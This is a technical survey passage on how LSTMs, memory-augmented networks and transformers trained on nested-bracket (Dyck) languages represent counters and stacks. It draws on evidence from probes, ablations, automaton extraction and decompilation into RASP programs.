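Sennhauser and Berwick gave their LSTMs an easier task, in which the next symbol was always a closing bracket and the network only had to choose between the two types. They generated a million strings of 100 symbols and used half for training. With 50 units, the error rate on the other half was 0.38%, and about 20 units were enough to reach 1%. However, the number of units needed to keep the error below 5% grew exponentially with the distance between the two brackets of a pair and with the nesting depth.

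Networks with ten units trained only on pairs that were 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on symbols apart made 5.4 times as many errors on the distances in between. For networks trained only on odd depths, the ratio for even depths was 5.9. Leaving out a random half of the distances or depths, or everything above a limit, led to much worse generalisation or none.

Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that the LSTMs had learned a statistical approximation rather than the rules of the language. The LSTMs' failure at greater depths is weak evidence for this, since a stack with a limited height would also fail there. Their failure at new distances is much stronger evidence, because any brackets that open and close inside a pair leave a stack unchanged, so a working stack would handle every distance equally well.

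Even so, like a stack, these LSTMs kept the brackets they still needed and lost most of the others. Sennhauser and Berwick froze a trained network with 20 units and trained a second LSTM to recover earlier brackets from its state. For the fourth-to-last bracket, the second LSTM got the type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if the bracket was still open, and 33% of the time if it had already closed. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

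The nesting depth was harder to recover. Even with 50 units, the estimate was off by 1.34 on average. A complete stack would contain the exact depth, which is its number of entries, but the task did not require the network to use it. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained an LSTM on a task that required detecting when no bracket was open, and they recovered the depth from its cell state with perfect accuracy. This does not show that the LSTM stored the order of the brackets, because depth is only a count.

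To look for the order, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained ten linear classifiers to read the top ten stack entries from the hidden state. The classifiers worked even on strings of up to 150 symbols, though the training strings had at most 50. But the researchers trained the classifiers together with the LSTM, so the classifiers' errors also changed the LSTM's weights. The experiment shows that an LSTM can learn to hold a readable stack when training rewards it for doing so, but not that a stack forms without that reward.

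### High scores that counting can explain

Some tasks based on Dyck-2 do not require a stack. Suzgun and colleagues describe an experiment by Skachkova, Trost and Klakow (2018), who removed the last bracket from Dyck-2 strings and trained networks to predict it. The LSTMs and GRUs were right almost every time.

The string `([])[[]` lacks only its last bracket. Counting each type separately gives no open round brackets and one open square bracket, so the missing symbol is `]`. This works for any string missing only its last bracket, because only one bracket is still open and the nesting order doesn't matter. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the task with a four-unit LSTM, the same size as the networks that had failed on Dyck-2. It reached perfect accuracy within a couple of passes through the training data, and its cell values again looked like counting.

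Counting can also help with brackets deeper inside a string. In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, Bernardy (2018) trained networks on strings of up to 10 symbols with five bracket types, then tested them on strings wrapped in five further pairs of brackets. The networks had to predict which of the five types of closing bracket was correct, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

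The accuracy of an LSTM with 40 units fell to about 60% at its worst position, then recovered to nearly 90% for the brackets at the end. This recovery is odd for a stack with fading entries, because the last bracket closes the first one, which is the furthest back. Bernardy attributes the recovery to the LSTM combining a count with a memory of the first symbol. When the count falls to one open bracket, the first symbol gives that bracket's type. Increasing the LSTM to 160 units helped only slightly.

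In Dyck-2, a network can often predict the type of the next closing bracket from counts alone. Suppose it tracks only how many round and square brackets are open, and each open bracket is equally likely to be either type. Its best prediction is the more common type. By a rough calculation, this is always right with one open bracket, right 75% of the time with two or three, and right 69% of the time with four. A network that also stores the last symbol does better, because a closing bracket that directly follows an opening bracket must match it.

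Two counts alone cannot explain an error rate as low as the 0.38% that Sennhauser and Berwick measured. But high average accuracy over all closing brackets can still hide poor performance on the few that require a stack. Suzgun and colleagues count a string as correct only if every prediction is right, which exposes such failures. Bernardy's breakdown by position also exposes them.

### What changes when depth has a limit

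Longer Dyck-2 strings usually nest more deeply, so a drop in accuracy on long strings could come from either length or depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the two by training and testing LSTMs on strings with at most ten brackets open at once. These are their averages for the five best settings:

| Language | Depth | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 102–150 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
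| Dyck-2 | no limit | 99.5% | 75.1% | not tested |
| Dyck-2 | up to 10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-3 | no limit | 97.3% | 54.0% | not tested |
| Dyck-3 | up to 10 | 99.7% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Dyck-4 | no limit | 97.8% | 50.7% | not tested |
| Dyck-4 | up to 10 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

With the depth limit, the LSTMs performed almost as well on Dyck-2 strings twice as long. In another experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on depths up to 15 and tested them on deeper strings of the same lengths. Accuracy fell gradually as depth increased, so depth seems to be the main obstacle.

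This is consistent with the memory limits of a fixed-precision network, which can store a stack of limited height and use it on strings of any length, but cannot store an unlimited stack. The failures on Dyck-2 do not rule out a stack of limited height.

### A bounded stack, slot by slot

Hewitt and colleagues worked out how an LSTM can hold such a stack for Dyck-(k,m). They divide the cell state into m slots, one for each bracket that can be open at once. The bottom of the stack is in slot 1, each further open bracket takes the next slot, and empty slots contain zeros. The output gate blocks every slot below the top of the stack, so the hidden state contains only the top entry and its position.

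When an opening bracket arrives, the candidate contains the bracket's code in every slot. The input gate is 1 in the first empty slot and 0 elsewhere, so only that slot receives the code. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, which preserves the older entries. When a closing bracket arrives, the input gate is 0 everywhere. The forget gate is 1 below the top entry and 0 from the top entry upwards, which erases only that entry.

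Here is the construction with three slots on the string `([])`. Each gate's three digits are its values in slots 1, 2 and 3.

| Symbol | Input gate | Forget gate | Slots afterwards | Output gate | Visible in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 | `(`, empty, empty | 1 1 1 | `(` in slot 1 |
| `[` | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 | `(`, `[`, empty | 0 1 1 | `[` in slot 2 |
| `]` | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | `(`, empty, empty | 1 1 1 | `(` in slot 1 |
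| `)` | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | all empty | 1 1 1 | nothing |

The network can predict the next symbol from its hidden state alone. The type of the top entry on the stack determines which closing bracket can follow. Another opening bracket can follow unless the last slot is full, and the string can end only if the stack is empty.

The simplest code for a bracket uses k units per slot, one for each type. A binary code needs only log₂ k units, rounded up, but the output layer cannot decode it reliably. With four types, one type could have the code 01 and another 11. If the output for 01 adds up the units where that code has a 1, it gets the same total from both types.

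Hewitt and colleagues solve this by storing each bit together with its opposite, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. An output that looks for 0110 now gets a total of 2 from the right code and at most 1 from any other. A further ⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units, which are always 1 in a full slot, let the output layer subtract the highest total that a wrong code can reach. Each slot then needs 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units, and the whole stack needs

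```
3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m
```

A DFA for the same language needs about kᵐ states, so the difference grows quickly:

| Bracket types (k) | Depth limit (m) | LSTM units | DFA states, without the reject state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 37,449 |
| 128 | 5 | 100 | about 35 billion |
| 100,000 | 3 | 150 | about 10¹⁵ |

No design can use far fewer units than this LSTM. The network needs a different state for each of the kᵐ stacks with m entries, which takes at least (m log₂ k)/p units with p bits each.

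Simple recurrent networks can also hold a bounded stack, but Hewitt and colleagues' construction for them needs twice as many units as the one for LSTMs. The top entry is always in the first slot, and the whole stack shifts by one slot at each push or pop. Because the network has only one recurrent matrix, it computes both the pushed and popped versions of the stack at every step, and the input symbol suppresses the wrong one. Finding a stack in a simple recurrent network might therefore require looking for entries that move between slots, whereas in an LSTM they could stay in place.

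### Whether trained LSTMs build one

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units given by their formula, using 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a depth limit of 3 or 5. They tested the networks on strings up to twice as long as any in training. After 20 million training symbols, the average error in predicting closing brackets was below 0.01% in every case.

With 128 bracket types and a depth limit of 5, a training set of 20 million symbols can cover at most 0.06% of the possible stacks. An LSTM that learned a separate state for each stack it saw could not handle the rest. The trained networks must therefore have stored the open brackets in a way that generalizes to new combinations, such as in a set of slots.

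The accuracy does not show that the LSTMs used slots, however. For two bracket types, the formula gives 2m units, so Suzgun and colleagues' four-unit LSTMs had room for only two slots. The eight-unit LSTMs that Bhattamishra and colleagues mention had room for four, yet they generalised to new Dyck-2 strings with no limit on depth. Those networks probably used intermediate cell values to store more than the construction's on-or-off code allows. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the exact mechanism in their trained LSTMs is unclear.

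One could test whether the network stores stack entries separately by exchanging parts of its state between runs, as Grant and colleagues did with counts. After `((` and `([`, the stacks differ only in their top entry. If one could find the directions in the cell state that hold that entry, copying the values along them from the second run into the first should make the network predict `]` as the next closing bracket and `)` as the one after it. Success at every level up to m would justify describing the network as a pushdown automaton with a stack of height m.

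### A network with an external stack

Another approach is to give the network a stack that it learns to use. Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the result, but an ordinary stack either pushes a symbol or does not. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) solved this problem in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* with a continuous stack, in which each symbol has a length between 0 and 1.

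A recurrent network acts as the controller. At each step it receives the input symbol, its previous state and a reading from the stack, and it produces a new state and an action between −1 and 1. A positive action pushes the input symbol with a length equal to the action's value. A negative action removes a length equal to its magnitude from the top of the stack, even if this cuts through a symbol. An action very close to zero leaves the stack unchanged.

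The reading covers the top of the stack to a depth of 1. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the stack contains these pieces, from bottom to top:

```
a 0.32    a 0.20    b 0.70    a 0.40
```

The reading is 0.40 of a and 0.60 of b. An action of −0.86 then removes the whole top piece and 0.46 of the b below it. The remaining stack has a total length of 0.76, so the next reading covers all of it, 0.52 of a and 0.24 of b. Because the controller reads to a fixed depth, a sliver left behind by a pop has only a tiny effect on the reading. If the controller read only the topmost piece, the sliver could change the reading from one symbol to another.

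The network accepts a string if a designated state unit ends near 1 and the stack is nearly empty. Training adjusts the controller to meet both conditions on valid strings and to violate at least one on invalid strings.

### From fractional actions to a pushdown automaton

Sun and colleagues turned the trained network into an ordinary pushdown automaton in four steps:

1. Round each action to −1, 0 or 1, usually with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. The stack then pushes and pops only whole symbols.
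2. Quantise the controller's states, either by grouping similar state vectors into clusters or by rounding each unit to a few fixed values.
3. Start with the initial state and an empty stack, try every input symbol, and record the next state and the action. Repeat this for each new combination of state and stack reading until no more appear.
4. Merge equivalent states. For this step, treat each combination of input symbol, stack reading and action as a single symbol, which allows the use of the standard method for shrinking a DFA.

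They applied the procedure to three languages. The language 1ⁿ0ⁿ is aⁿbⁿ with different letters, and the palindromes have a c in the middle.

| Language | Trained network | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | correct up to length 20, with errors on longer strings | corrected all the network's errors in a sample of strings of 50 to 100 symbols |
| 1ⁿ0ⁿ | correct up to length 20 | an automaton with four states |
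| Palindromes | 4 errors on the 29,523 strings up to length 9 | no errors on the 21,523,359 strings up to length 15 |

The automata often did better than the networks because rounding removes the errors that build up in the continuous stack. For example, the network wrongly rejected the palindrome `ababcbaba`. It pushed the first four letters almost completely and correctly pushed very little of the c. Its four pops should each have had length 1, but their lengths were 1.00, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.28. By the last letter, earlier errors had left a mixture of a and b at the top of the stack, which weakened the final pop. A length of 1.08 was still on the stack when the string ended.

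As with a rounded LSTM counter, the automaton therefore describes the network only until these errors grow large enough to change an answer.

The palindrome automaton also contains a rule that the network had not fully learned. Palindromes were too hard for the usual controllers, so Sun and colleagues gave the stack action a more elaborate set of weights and added a hint to the training. Under this hint, the network had to enter a trap state as soon as a string could no longer become a palindrome. Training on that string then stopped, so the network never learned what to do afterwards. Even with quantised states, it sometimes left the trap, as it did on `bbcbabacabab`. Sun and colleagues made the trap permanent in their automaton, and when they tested the quantised network, they likewise rejected a string as soon as the network entered the trap.

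The extracted automaton has seven states, including the trap, whereas the simplest one the researchers knew has three, including the trap. The extra states record details of recent letters that the task does not require. The extracted automaton therefore preserves some of the network's own way of solving the problem, although both automata accept the same language.

Of the three languages, only the palindromes require a real stack. Sun and colleagues point out that the stack for balanced parentheses is just a counter, because its actions never depend on which symbol it contains. The same holds for 1ⁿ0ⁿ. Sun and colleagues did not train a network on Dyck-2.

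### Readable stacks for Dyck-2

In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with several kinds of external memory on nested brackets. The networks had eight hidden units and were trained on 5,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, a simple recurrent network with a stack averaged 99.99% accuracy over ten runs. Plain LSTMs with the same number of units averaged 1.39%, and the best reached 4.10%.

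A design called the Baby-NTM gave the most readable results. Its memory is a row of 104 numbers. At each step, the controller blends five operations that shift or rotate the row, then adds a new value to the first position. Suzgun and colleagues plotted the strength of each operation in one network as it read a Dyck-2 string.

The network mainly used one operation for `(` and another for `[`. Both act as a push, shifting the existing values one place to the right and making room for a new one. For either closing bracket, the network popped the stack by shifting the values to the left and dropping the first. It also kept a distinctive value of about 0.45 at the bottom of the stack, which let it detect when no brackets were open. A network trained on Dyck-3 used a similar marker.

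These plots show stack actions in one network for each language, but Suzgun and colleagues did not extract a full transition table. Over ten runs on Dyck-2, the version in the plots had a median accuracy of 99.91%, but its mean was 68.73% and its worst run scored 0%. The memory has 104 positions, so even a perfect network of this kind can hold only a bounded stack.

Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, build the quantisation into the network. The controller's states are 0 or 1, and its actions are a whole push, a whole pop or nothing, so nothing needs rounding after training. For Dyck-2, they found that inserting some of the grammar's rules into the network beforehand was critical for it to train successfully and generalise to longer strings. An automaton extracted from such a network would partly reflect the rules its designers put in.

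### Why a supplied stack proves little about plain networks

An external stack keeps its entries in order by design. For Dyck-2, the controller only has to learn to push at opening brackets, pop at closing ones and use the top entry. A plain LSTM also has to learn how to store the entries, including how to add one without disturbing the others and how to recover the one below after removing the top entry.

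Alongside his LSTMs, Bernardy tested a recurrent unit with a built-in stack, which generalised perfectly to the deeper strings. When he gave it too small a stack, it failed on the last bracket of strings that nested too deeply. The unit's number of trainable weights does not depend on the stack's height, so one can enlarge the stack after training without retraining the network. An LSTM cannot be enlarged this way, because adding cells also adds weights that it would have to learn.

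The form of the extracted machine is also less informative when the network is built with a stack. Sun and colleagues' procedure always produces a pushdown automaton, even for a language that needs only a counter. Showing that the stack matters requires finding transitions that depend on which symbol is at the top, as in the palindrome automaton.

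## Counters and stacks in transformers trained on bracket languages

Da Silva and Yovine extracted pushdown grammars by querying a transformer, but the grammars do not show how the transformer keeps track of brackets. In a recurrent network, one can look for a counter or a stack in the state. A transformer carries no state from one symbol to the next, but it has access to the whole prefix, so it can recompute the depth, or find the open bracket that must be closed next, at each position.

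A transformer holds one vector for each position in the string, which starts as an encoding of the symbol there. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, one or more heads score the positions that a given position can attend to and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each head then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the given position's vector. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. In the trained networks below, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

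### A count as an average

The simplest way for a head to count is to give every position the same weight. If each `(` contributes +1 and each `)` contributes −1, the average after n symbols is the depth divided by n:

| Symbols read | Average at depth 1 | Average at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 51 | 0.0196 | 0.0588 |
| 501 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| 5,001 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

The average is zero exactly when the depth is zero, so a zero test works at every length in exact arithmetic. But the values for different depths move closer together as the string grows, and the same average can correspond to different depths. For example, an average of 0.2 means depth 1 after 5 symbols and depth 10 after 50.

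Small errors in the weights therefore do more damage on long strings. If a head gives opening brackets 1% more weight than closing ones, its average after a balanced string of any length is about 0.005 instead of 0. A single open bracket contributes only 1/n, which is less than this error once n passes 200. The counting step shrinks with length while the error stays constant, unlike in an LSTM, where the step is fixed and drift grows.

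A special marker at the start of the input helps a transformer read the depth. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, point out that without a marker, equal attention weights give the same result for a prefix and for that prefix repeated. Both `(` and `((` have an average of 1, for example. With a marker, after n brackets at depth d, the brackets contribute d/(n + 1) and the marker contributes 1/(n + 1), so their ratio is d at any length. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can then undo the shrinking without changing this ratio.

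### A stack as a pointer into the input

To process nested brackets of several types, a transformer only has to find the most recent opening bracket that has not yet been closed. It doesn't have to copy the open brackets into a stack, because they are still in the input.

Wen and colleagues discuss a two-layer design by Yao and colleagues (2021) that uses bracket depth to find the top of the stack. The first layer computes the depth of each bracket, and the second attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, which is the top of the stack. In `([]`, the depths after the three symbols are 1, 2 and 1. The latest opening bracket at the current depth of 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

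*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes another construction, for one type of bracket nested at most two deep. It matches brackets from the inside out, using attention that picks a single position instead of averaging. On `(())(()())`, a first round of layers finds the three innermost pairs and marks their brackets as matched. In the next round, each position attends to its nearest unmatched neighbours, which pairs off the remaining four brackets. The transformer accepts if nothing is left over. It rejects `((()))` because the outermost pair is left over.

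If attention scores have a fixed range, attending to a single bracket also gets harder as strings grow. A matching bracket that scores 8.5 higher than every other position receives 98% of the attention among 100 positions but only about 33% among 10,000.

### Reading depth from the final layer

Tiwari and colleagues looked for counts in transformers trained on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-k with k = 2, 4 and 6. Each transformer had one layer with four heads and was trained to predict the set of symbols that could come next. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal vectors. Each bracket type had its own probe, which predicted that type's depth from the output of the transformer's layer. They describe these depths as stack heights, but stacks of this kind are just counters.

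Even linear probes were accurate. To check that the probes were not just memorising their training data, Tiwari and colleagues also trained probes on randomised depths, and these did far worse. They also tested their method on a transformer with a known algorithm, which they built with Tracr. Tracr turns programs in RASP, a small language modelled on the operations of a transformer, into transformer weights. The probes recovered the depth from this transformer too.

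Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists the gap in accuracy between real and randomised probes for several languages:

| Language | Gap for one linear probe |
|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 48.8 points |
| Shuffle-2 | 68.7 points |
| Shuffle-4 | 83.6 points |
| Shuffle-6 | 85.8 points |

Languages with more counters give better results. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is because each depth changes less often when there are more bracket types. But a probe uses one position at a time, so how large the depth gets may matter more than how often it changes. In a Shuffle-6 string of 50 symbols, each type has about eight brackets and its depth will rarely exceed four, whereas a probe for Dyck-1 has to distinguish many more values.

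Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses the depths. Singh did, with transformers of the same design. Singh took the weight matrix W of a linear depth probe and computed its main direction w, the direction in the transformer's vectors to which the probe responds most strongly. Singh then removed a fraction α of each final vector h's component along w:

```
h′ = h − α (w · h) w
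```

On Shuffle-6, removing the whole component reduced accuracy on complete strings to almost zero. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Results for k = 2, 4 and 8 are in the paper's appendix.

Accuracy on complete strings exaggerates the damage, because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, a network that was right at 90% of positions would get 0.5% of 50-symbol strings right. The random directions are also a weak comparison, because in 64 dimensions a random direction captures on average only 1/64 of a vector's squared length.

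The experiment changed only the final vectors, which go straight to the output layer. It shows that the output layer depends on the direction the probe found, but not how the transformer computed the depth or whether any earlier step used it. Singh takes the collapse as a sign that the transformer has no backup encoding of the depth. However, a backup encoding at an earlier step could not have prevented the collapse, because only the output layer runs after the change.

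The result does not show that the transformer uses a full count either. In Shuffle-6, the output layer only needs to test whether each depth is above zero. The probe's main direction may be the one that separates zero from all other depths. If so, removing it would destroy this test whether or not the transformer uses the exact depth.

### Blocking attention to the matching bracket

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found almost the opposite for nested brackets. Their transformers had two layers with one head each. The basic ones learned Dyck-(20,10), and four harder variants of the language had 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18. The basic transformers scored between 98.2% and 100% on the main measure, which was accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

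In the second layer, over 98% of the attention went to the matching opening bracket, compared with under 2% if the head had spread its attention evenly. A linear probe could also read the depth, but in the basic transformer its predictions explained only 44% of the variance on ordinary test strings and did worse than always guessing the mean on longer or deeper ones. In the harder variants, probes explained between 71% and 89% of the variance.

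Sharma and colleagues then removed different kinds of information. Besides depth, they tested the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting defines. The figures for distance come from a basic transformer, and the other figures come from the harder variants.

| What they removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The depth direction | none |
| Two dimensions that encode distance | 0.000 |
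| Two random dimensions | −0.197 |
| Attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 |
| Attention to a random position | −0.014 |

After blocking the match, accuracy was close to chance. It was 4.6% with 20 bracket types (chance is 5%), 3.3% with 30 (chance is 3.3%), and 2.2% and 2.7% in the two variants with 40 (chance is 2.5%). The transformers had therefore lost all their information about which type to close.

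To find where the transformer retrieves the bracket type, Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket to another type, which made the transformer predict the wrong closing bracket. They then restored the original vector at the closing position at different stages of the computation. Restoring it before the second layer's attention did not help, but restoring it afterwards always corrected the prediction. They acknowledge that the later restoration was bound to work, because everything after it depends only on the restored vector. The failure at the earlier stage is the informative result, because it shows that the type had not yet reached that position.

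### Whether the two ablation results conflict

The difference probably arises because the two tasks need different information at the output. On Shuffle-6, the correct answer at every position depends on six counts, whereas in Dyck-(k,m), the type of the next closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack. Depth determines whether the string can end and whether another bracket can open, but Sharma and colleagues' main measure covers neither prediction. A transformer could lose its depth information, get both predictions wrong, and still get a perfect score on that measure.

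It also matters where the intervention is made. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the final layer and appear to have removed the depth direction there. By then, the second layer's attention has already found the matching bracket. If the transformer uses depth as an address, as in Yao and colleagues' design, removing it there is too late to make a difference.

Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions their probes had found from the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention scores. Removing 8 dimensions lowered the attention to the matching bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.89. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the information in those directions. But they give no comparison with random dimensions for this test. In the final vectors, removing 8 random dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.485, so some of the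 drop in attention may have come from removing dimensions at all, whichever they were.

The explanation therefore fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it on a single network. One could remove depth from the final vectors of a Dyck-(k,m) transformer and score all its predictions. If the explanation is right, the transformer should still choose the correct type of closing bracket but make mistakes about when the string can end and when another bracket can open. Removing depth after the first layer should also disrupt its choice of type. If the depth probe is weak, removing its direction may leave most of the depth information in place and spoil the test.

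### Decompiling a transformer into a program

Probes test for a quantity that the researcher has chosen in advance. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead translate the whole transformer into a program and simplify it until a person can read it. They use a version of RASP with four main operations:

- `select` scores earlier positions, as attention does.
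- `aggregate` averages information from them, using weights based on those scores.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, as the feed-forward network does.
- `project` turns the result into scores for the possible next symbols.

The method has three stages:

1. Translate the transformer exactly. Each route that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable, expressed in terms of symbols and positions. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation.
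2. Prune the program. Training switches off as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the transformer's. At the same time, it fits the linear replacements for layer normalisation.
3. Replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the previous position", wherever the program still behaves like the transformer.

The exact translation can be very long. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer transformer was translated into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer one into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both programs to the same three lines.

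Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of test strings. For formal languages, a match means the program and the transformer predict the same set of possible next symbols at every position. They trained the transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and compared them with the programs on strings of up to 150. All these strings were valid, so the comparison does not test whether the two match on invalid strings.

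The shortest bracket program came from a one-layer transformer trained on Dyck-1 with at most four brackets open at once. With `a` as the opening bracket and `b` as the closing one, it is, in slightly simplified notation:

```
1. shares  = aggregate(weights: equal, values: token)
2. scores  = element_wise_op(shares)
3. logits  = project(scores, unchanged)
4. allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 computes what share of the input so far consists of a's, of b's and of the start marker. Line 2 does most of the work. The method found no simple function to replace it, so Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from examples of its inputs and outputs:

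- `a` can follow if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than four times the marker's share.
- `b` can follow if there are more a's than b's.
- The string can end if the two shares are equal.

Here is how the rule works on the string `aaaabbbb`:

| Read so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of marker | Can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 1 | a, end |
| `a` | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | a, b |
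| `aaaa` | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | b |
| `aaaab` | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | a, b |
| `aaaabbbb` | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | a, end |

This is the averaging counter, with the start marker as its unit. The program matched the transformer on 99% of the test strings. After 150 symbols, one unit is 1/151, so a threshold halfway between depths 3 and 4 is only 0.0033 from either.

A DFA with five live states accepts this depth-limited language. L* should return that DFA, which describes the same behaviour but does not show that the transformer compares shares. Deleting the depth limit from the program's rule for `a` would make it a program for unlimited Dyck-1, but Huang and colleagues did not train a transformer on that language.

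Other depth limits gave less tidy results:

| Depth limit | Layers | Transformer's accuracy, 101–150 symbols | Lines in program | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 9 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | failed | – |
| 4 | 1 | 98.3% | 4 | 99% |
| 12 | 4 | 97.4% | 14 | 99% |

At depth 2, the attention weights a's and b's differently, and later lines compensate. At depth 12, the program computes two averages and uses the second to correct errors in the first.

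The transformer for depth 3 was perfectly accurate, but no linear operation could replace its layer normalisation. Decompilation worked for depths 2, 4 and 12, so the problem was probably with this particular transformer rather than the language. The transformer may have used layer normalisation to undo the division by length, which a linear operation cannot do.

Of the transformers trained on the 17 formal languages, all of them regular, 14 generalised to longer strings, and decompilation worked for nine of these. The five failures were the depth-3 bracket language, strings without three 0s in a row, repetitions of `aaaa`, repetitions of `abab`, and strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which only 2s follow the last 0. In each case, layer normalisation was essential. Decompilation also failed for the three transformers that did not generalise. Two of their languages depend on the remainder of a count,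 such as whether the number of 1s is even. An average is poorly suited to this, because adding one 1 to a string of length n changes the answer but moves the average by only about 1/n.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a class of limited-precision programs computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a version of RASP based on comparing counts. These programs do not use positions, their parameters meet certain conditions, and they round every result to a fixed number of bits. The proof assumes that numbers always round down. With steps of 1/256, an average of −0.001 rounds down to −1/256 and stays negative, while +0.001 rounds down to 0, so a test for "at least zero" works at every length. If numbers rounded to the nearest step, both averages would become 0, and the test would no longer detect a single extra closing bracket.

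### Many solutions to the same bracket task

Wen and colleagues warn against inferring an algorithm from attention patterns. They prove that a two-layer transformer can handle depth-limited Dyck-k strings of any length even when its second layer attends equally to every position, so that layer doesn't need to single out the matching bracket.

This works because matched brackets can cancel. Suppose the first layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth. An opening bracket then contributes a vector v for its type and level, and its closing bracket contributes −v. For the prefix `([]`, the total is

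```
v(round, 1) + v(square, 2) − v(square, 2)  =  v(round, 1)
```

Only the unclosed brackets remain, each at its own level. The average therefore contains the whole stack, divided by the length, in much the same form as the slots in Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM. The transformers that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way reached over 99% accuracy.

Under certain conditions, this cancellation is also necessary for perfect predictions at every length. If each matched pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up as more pairs were inserted, until they outweighed the brackets that are still open. For nearly perfect predictions on strings of length N, the remainder relative to the total can be at most a constant divided by N. This bound resembles the limit on drift in an LSTM counter.

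Many attention patterns meet this condition, and ordinary training finds very different ones. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(2,4) from 40 random starting points and compared their attention on the same 16-symbol prefix. The average squared difference between two transformers' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The transformers were at least 97% accurate, but most did not focus on the last open bracket.

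Transformers trained on bracket strings of under 28 symbols generalised poorly to strings of 400 to 500. Those in which matched pairs cancelled more completely did better. Wen and colleagues therefore penalised the model during training if its prediction changed when extra matched brackets were added to the start of a string, which improved accuracy on long strings.

Sharma and colleagues' transformers did focus attention on the matching bracket. The size of the task may explain the difference. Dyck-(2,4) has only 8 combinations of bracket type and nesting level, which easily fit into Wen and colleagues' 50-dimensional vectors. Dyck-(20,10) has 200, and Sharma and colleagues' vectors had at most 64 dimensions, so looking up one bracket may be easier to learn than storing them all. One of Sharma and colleagues' additional training runs, though, reached similar accuracy with the specialised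 attention in the first layer instead of the second.

Blocking the matching bracket would also hurt a transformer that averages, because the total would no longer include the top entry. The stronger evidence that Sharma and colleagues' transformers look up the match is that almost all the attention goes to it and that blocking other positions hurts performance so little.

A transformer may also store much more than a count. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, hid Dyck-1 strings of 20 brackets among random symbols and trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. The current depth left 58% to 84% of the variation in the transformer's internal vectors unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%. There are only 16,796 balanced strings of this length, so memorising prefixes may have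 been feasible. The experiment did not test which of the stored information the transformer used, and that information could still include a count.

Transformers with different internal connections can still simplify to the same program. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers to find the most frequent letter. Pruning left seven different networks of connections, but all ten transformers yielded the same program. The researchers did not repeat this test for brackets, although their three bracket programs all compare the proportions of opening and closing brackets.

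## Checking an extracted machine against the network

An extracted machine can match the language the network was meant to learn, the answers the network gives, or the way the network works inside. These are separate claims, and a machine can pass on one and fail on another:

| Machine | Network | Intended language | Network's answers | Network's workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state counter machine | Weiss and colleagues' aⁿbⁿ LSTM | matches | match up to n = 256 | match, apart from small errors in the steps |
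| 514-state DFA | the same LSTM | matches up to n = 256 | match up to n = 256 | do not match |
| Two-rule Dyck-1 grammar | da Silva and Yovine's bidirectional transformer | matches | match on balanced strings only | not tested |
| Counter that goes up, then down | Grant and colleagues' transformers | matches | match for the numbers tested | do not match |

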